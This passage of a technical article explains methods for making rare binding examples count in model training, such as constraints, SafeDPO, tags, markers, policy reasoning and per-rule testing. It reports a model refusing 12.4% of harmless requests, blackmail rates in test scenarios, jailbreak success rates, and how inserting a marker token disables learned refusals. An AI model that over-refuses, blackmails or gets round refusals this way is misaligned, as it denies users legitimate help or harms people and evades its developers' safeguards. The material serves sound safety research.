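(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + Σⱼ λⱼ(ℓⱼ − b)

The first sum runs over all *N* examples and the second over the marked ones. Training adjusts the model to lower this total. After each step it also updates the multipliers λⱼ, which start at zero:

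λⱼ ← max(0, λⱼ + η(ℓⱼ − b))

A multiplier is a weight that grows while its example violates the limit. Suppose the pharmacy sets the limit *b* at 0.105, which requires a probability of at least 0.9. A refusal with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, so with η = 0.0001 its multiplier rises by 0.00068 per step. That increase is 6.8 times the weight of an ordinary conversation, which is 1/10,000. If the loss has not changed after 100 steps, the refusal counts about 680 times as much as an ordinary conversation. The multiplier grows more slowly as the loss falls, and it shrinks once the loss is below the limit.

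The developer therefore does not have to guess the weight. With 60 old conversations opposing 20 marked refusals, the multipliers should settle at values that give each refusal 27 times the ordinary weight, the same figure as before. If the number of opposing conversations doubled, the multipliers would rise further.

For a language model, the limit on loss should cover only the tokens that determine whether the model follows the rule. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.9 and the next 29 have 0.8 each, the whole text has a loss of 6.6. Forcing that below 0.105, the loss of the first token alone, would make the model memorize the wording.

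A mislabelled example does more harm under constraints than under any other method. A weighted example has a fixed weight, so enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. A constraint's multiplier keeps rising until the model gives the example's wrong answer. If two marked examples have the same input and opposite answers, no model can satisfy both, and their multipliers grow without limit.

### Feasible Learning

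Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues tested an extreme version in *Feasible Learning* (2025). Instead of minimizing average loss, they set a limit on the loss of every training example and accepted any model that met all the limits. On CIFAR-10, requiring a probability of at least 0.6 for each label gave 92% test accuracy, compared with 93% for ordinary training. They also applied the method when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. On unseen preference pairs, the model had fewer very high losses and fewer very low losses than after ordinary training.

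Conflicting labels caused the problem the formula predicts. A dataset of faces labelled with ages contained duplicate pictures with different ages, and the researchers deliberately required zero error. Some multipliers kept growing and destabilized training. Requiring a perfect fit raised the largest squared error on the training set to 0.87, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training.

Their solution gives each example some slack uⱼ, so that its loss may reach b + uⱼ, and penalizes the sum of the squared slacks. The multipliers then stop growing. With a well-chosen penalty weight, the largest squared training error fell to 0.30, and the average test error was also lower than with ordinary training. However, fitting the hardest training faces did not help with the hardest new ones, and the largest test error was 11.4, compared with 11.1.

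Slack turns a strict requirement back into one that training can trade off against others. If the pharmacy applied the slack version to all 80 conversations about children, with a required probability of 0.6, the refusal's probability would settle at about 0.46. That is much better than the 0.25 under the NLL, because large violations are penalized more than small ones, but the assistant would still usually state a dose. The company has to constrain only the 20 refusals and not the 60 old conversations, so this method, like all the others, requires knowing which examples to trust.

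The multipliers can at least help find mistakes. Among the faces with large multipliers but small final errors, Ramirez and colleagues found an unusually old person, a blurred picture and a person who appeared more than once with different recorded ages. If one of the pharmacy's bound refusals needed a far larger multiplier than the other 19, someone should check it for a mistake.

A large network can satisfy separate limits on 20 conversations by memorizing them, so meeting those limits is little evidence that it would meet a similar limit on a new conversation. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) sets a stricter standard, requiring that a learner, with high probability, come close to satisfying its constraints beyond the sample. The amount of data needed for this may grow with the number of constraints.

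### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, brought a hard constraint into preference training without any multipliers. Their ideal model gives unsafe answers a probability of zero and otherwise follows people's preferences. To approach it, they use data in which each answer has a mark for safe or unsafe, separate from the label for the better answer:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
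- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two change places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Training then uses the DPO loss, with an optional margin Δ that widens the required gap between safe and unsafe answers. With Δ = 2, the factor scaling a new refusal pair's gradient starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5.

In the pharmacy's case, this could use the company's knowledge of its own policy to settle the conflict between old and new labels before training begins. If staff mark every dose for a child as unsafe, that reverses the 60 old pairs that rank a dose above a refusal, and all 80 pairs then favour refusing. But if they wrongly mark an adult's correct dose as unsafe, they reverse a good pair and train the model to refuse adults. The constraint also holds only for the ideal model. In practice, a reordered pair has no more protection than any other, so a robust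 loss could still suppress it if it were rare.

Kim's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and tested it on *XSTest*'s 200 unsafe and 250 harmless requests. When the team only deleted pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe, the model answered 26.5% of the unsafe requests safely. With SafeDPO it answered all of them safely, compared with 84.5% for SafeRLHF, an older method that limits average harm. But the SafeDPO model also refused 12.4% of the harmless requests, while the SafeRLHF model refused 3.2%. The team attributes this to the hard constraint, which makes a model cautious whenever a harmless request resembles an unsafe one.

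## Tags, written rules and tests

Weights and constraints change how strongly training pushes a model towards an example's answer. A developer can also put the information in the data, as a tag on the example or a sentence that states the rule. The model then has to learn what the tag or sentence means, and only a test can show whether it has.

### Tags with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a name, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and questions with answers used only the alias, such as what xyz did for a living. The definitions began with one of two meaningless tags, each a random string of six characters. Definitions with one tag always agreed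 with the answers elsewhere in the data, while those with the other tag never did.

The team then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags, but without questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model answered correctly more often if the definition had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded the difference. The team describes the effect as small but significant. The training losses for the two kinds of definition were practically identical, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the effect.

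A tag's effect depended on how often the definitions with that tag were right. When they were right only half the time, the tag made no difference. When the reliable tag's definitions were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with that tag than on true definitions with the other, even though the question-and-answer pairs contradicted the false ones. Tags might therefore help outvoted examples. If the pharmacy tagged every statement that its pharmacists had checked, and the rest of the data agreed with most of those statements, a tagged statement of the rule about children might count for more than the 60 old conversations. A tag that appeared only on the 20 refusals would have no such record of agreeing with other data.

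There are good reasons not to depend on this effect. The data were artificial, and the effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. It weakened as batches grew and effectively disappeared when each training step used nearly all the data. It also appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why, in one test, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Even at its best, a tag makes an example stronger evidence without making it binding.

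### Marking what the model should not imitate

A marker can also go on the examples that conflict with a rule. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) wanted a model to refuse hazardous biology questions but still answer harmless ones. They continued a model's pretraining on biology texts, with a special marker token before each sentence that a scoring formula rated as hazardous. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker just before each answer. For 500 of these questions, they added a second copy with a refusal and no marker. The provider leaves the marker out in normal use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

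Without the marker, the 2,000 answers would override the 500 refusals. The marker puts the answers and refusals in different contexts, so the model can learn both.

The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model that had to write its own answers, in percent. The harmless questions were about virology.

| Training | Hazardous questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Harmless questions answered correctly |
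|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.5 | 0 | 34.3 |
| Refusals only | 94.7 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| Refusals and marked answers | 87.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |

The marked answers made the refusals more selective, but the model also failed to refuse a few more hazardous questions. In a multiple-choice version, the model refused 86.3% of hazardous questions without the marker and none when the provider inserted it at the start of the answer. When users typed the marker into their question, the model still refused 88.8%. Someone with a copy of the model's weights could insert the marker at the start of the answer, so the method suits only models that stay on the provider's servers.

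The pharmacy could put such a marker before the doses in its 60 old conversations and leave the 20 refusals unmarked. This would keep the other information in the old conversations without letting the doses override the rule. But Lee and colleagues had 500 refusals, and their result also depended on marking the pretraining text. When they used the marker only in fine-tuning, the model answered 36.9% of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 17.9% for the full method.

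### Training on the text of a policy

A written rule such as "Do not state a dose for a child" names the group it covers. A learner given only examples has to infer that group.

The simplest way to use such a sentence is to include it in every prompt. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a comprehensive policy makes prompts long, and deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method from 2024, addresses this by training the model to identify and apply the relevant policies itself. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, rebuilt its fine-tuning stage in three steps:

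1. Sort requests by type of harm. Give a model each request with the policy for its type, and have it write out its reasoning about the policy before it answers.
2. Have a second model discard poor reasoning and poor answers.
3. Fine-tune on the request, the reasoning and the answer, leaving the policy text out.

Since the policy is missing in the third step, the model can predict the reasoning well only if it learns to recall the policy. For a rare rule, a refusal is no longer surprising once the reasoning has mentioned that the patient is a child and that the pharmacist handles such cases. The improbable part is now the first mention of the rule in the reasoning, and a robust loss could suppress that instead.

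Jin's team also compared this with other kinds of training, using 500 requests each time. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of PAIR and PAP, two attacks that disguise harmful requests, against two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Training answers | LLaMA-3, PAIR | LLaMA-3, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training added | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
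| Bare refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning from a short rule with cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

Bare refusals did best in three of the four columns, but they also made the models refuse many harmless requests. The short rule with cases beat the detailed rules every time. Jin and colleagues conclude that cases generalize better than long lists of rules, but their comparison changed both the length of the rules and whether cases were included.

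### Explanations and firm rules

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps, a few of which are absolute. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that these hard constraints include a ban on helping with biological weapons, and that the company uses the constitution directly in training, to produce synthetic data and rank responses. Calling a constraint hard makes the company's intent clear, but the model can still fail to learn the constraint from the training data that the constitution shapes.

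The best evidence for adding explanations comes from the same company. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant turned down a chance to behave unethically. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on similar test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the replies also gave good reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, the rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The researchers judge that principles and demonstrations work best together.

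OpenAI had less success with documents. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, and another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. After further training on mathematics, coding and reasoning, the two models behaved much the same in realistic tests. The documents were fictional scenarios, not explanations of a policy, and the later training included no safety data. Kutasov's team found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. What a model learns from documents may need to be reinforced by later training, which fits the earlier finding that such documents work less well without any direct demonstration.

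Adding a rule to examples doesn't always help. In *Watch and Learn* (2026), a model had to infer a rule from a few pictures with answers and apply it to a new picture. Training without stating the rule raised two scores by 17.0 and 22.0 points. When the training prompts also stated the rule, the gains were only 12.1 and 12.3 points, because the model learned to read the rule and paid less attention to the examples. This was a handicap because the test required learning from examples, but it wouldn't harm the pharmacy as long as the prompt included the rule whenever the assistant needed it. Training with the stated rule but no examples barely helped. On one set of tasks, the average score was 59.0 before training, 61.5 after training with only the rule, and 76.2 after training on examples with the rule hidden.

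Examples can also add little to a good definition. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measured how well models could recover a judging criterion from a written message. A name and definition conveyed 0.046 bits on average, and adding examples raised this to 0.048. The average gain was lowered by the 131 of 236 criteria that received no examples. If the other 105 accounted for the whole gain, they would still have gained only about 0.0045 bits each on average. This experiment put the examples in a prompt and did not train on them.

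### When rules interact

A written rule helps only if the model applies it correctly, and exceptions make this harder. The pharmacy's rule is an exception to a general instruction to answer dosage questions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply such policies, using 1,000 conversations and 3,000 sets of rules. A model read the rules and a conversation, then had to list exactly the rules the conversation violated.

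The easiest policies contained rules that a model could check one at a time. The next level added exceptions that can waive another rule and conditional rules that can make another rule stricter. The hardest level rewrote everything in terms of an invented framework. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, found the exact set of violations in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

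Accuracy on any single rule is higher than these scores suggest. The policies average about 20 rules, and a model that judged each one independently with 97% accuracy would get the whole set right about 54% of the time. By the same calculation, 35% corresponds to 95% accuracy per rule, and 13% to about 90%. The second level also adds rules, so the longer policies may explain part of the drop. Still, an error in one conversation out of 20 is a lot for a rule that a company wants its assistant to follow every time. A guard model that misreads an exception could also discard correct training examples or reward wrong ones.

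### Tests for each rule

Losing the pharmacy's rule lowers accuracy on an ordinary test set by only 0.2 percentage points, but a test of the rule itself would reveal the failure immediately.

Some developers and researchers now test rules separately. In one evaluation, OpenAI uses prompts that target individual clauses of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and checks each answer against the relevant clause. A project at MATS, an AI safety research programme, splits such documents into separately testable statements, 205 for Anthropic's constitution and 197 for the Model Spec.

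*Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026) shows that an average can hide large differences between rules. A model managing simulated purchases had to suspend actions that were no longer justified when circumstances changed, and continue with the rest. Fine-tuning raised agreement with the correct decisions to between 77% and 92%, compared with 45% to 63% for three models without fine-tuning. The table shows how many cases went as described for particular rules.

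| Behaviour | Original training set | Three models with enriched training sets | Two larger models without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly suspended an action that still had another justification (34 cases) | 26 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Correctly suspended an action whose permission had lapsed (55) | 13 | 26–41 | 0–4 |
| Correctly kept an action with independent permission (18) | 12 | 6–9 | 6–15 |
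| Correctly limited the last action in a forbidden combination (19) | 0 | 0–3 | 13–14 |

The original training set had no cases with an alternative justification, and none of the training sets had a forbidden combination. Every prompt stated both rules and gave an example of each, yet the fine-tuned models often broke them. In the scenarios with forbidden combinations, the model fine-tuned on the original training set matched 96% of the correct decisions on average but got all 19 forbidden combinations wrong.

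Rarity does not explain every failure. The models also had to report illegitimate messages, and about 24% of the training examples included such a report. But none of the four fine-tuned models reported any in the tests, and Abouzahra does not know why. Each training set had only one training run, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

The second and third rows show why a rule should be tested on cases where it applies and cases where it doesn't. The enriched training sets taught models to suspend more actions, including some they should have kept. Abouzahra recommends pairs of cases that look alike but require opposite treatment. For the pharmacy, a pair could be the same dosage question asked for an adult and for a child. Questions about storing children's medicine would show whether the model refuses too broadly.

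### How many tests are enough

Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in a share *r* of the conversations where it applies. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − r)^n. To rule out a violation rate of *r* or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

For small *r*, this is about 3/*r*. The last column gives the number of tests needed if the assistant fails exactly one.

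| Violation rate to rule out | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

One test is enough to detect a completely lost rule, because the assistant will fail it. Ten passes rule out a violation rate above 26%. Showing that violations are rare takes many more tests, and even a perfect score on Abouzahra's 34 cases would rule out only rates above 8.4%. The pharmacy also has to write its tests deliberately, because it would need about 150,000 random conversations to find 299 about children.

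The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the conversations the assistant will have. If all 299 tests are rewordings of the same question about the same syrup, they provide little more evidence than a single test.

Testing many rules takes even more tests. With 299 tests for each of the 205 statements from Anthropic's constitution, a developer needs 61,295 tests. If every rule had a violation rate of exactly 1%, about ten would still pass by luck. To have 95% confidence in all 205 bounds at once, the developer needs 828 tests per rule.

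### A practical sequence

A developer who wants certain examples to be binding can combine these measures in four steps.

1. Record which examples are binding, along with the rule each one teaches and who approved it. Keep this record outside the text of the examples. Look for older examples that contradict the rule and correct, remove or mark them. Have a second person check the binding examples.

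2. Exempt the binding examples from every filter, including loss truncation, automatic relabelling and deduplication. Count them after each stage of data preparation. If the pharmacy put in 20 refusals and 3 come out, it should find out before training starts.

3. Log the loss and weight of each binding example during training. Measure the loss on the word fragments that decide whether the model follows the rule, not on the whole answer. A loss that stays high means the model isn't learning the rule. A low loss is not enough to show that it is, as the missing reports in Abouzahra's experiment make clear. Those models predicted at least 99.95% of their training fragments correctly.

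4. Test on new cases, preferably written by someone who has not seen the training examples. Include cases where the rule does not apply. If the model fails and the developer adds similar examples to the training data, write a fresh set of tests, because training on scenarios like the test can improve the score and little else. Kutasov and colleagues saw this when training on imitations of their own test scenarios reduced misbehaviour there but not in a broader audit. Repeat the tests after every later round of training, which may weaken a rule that the model had already learned.
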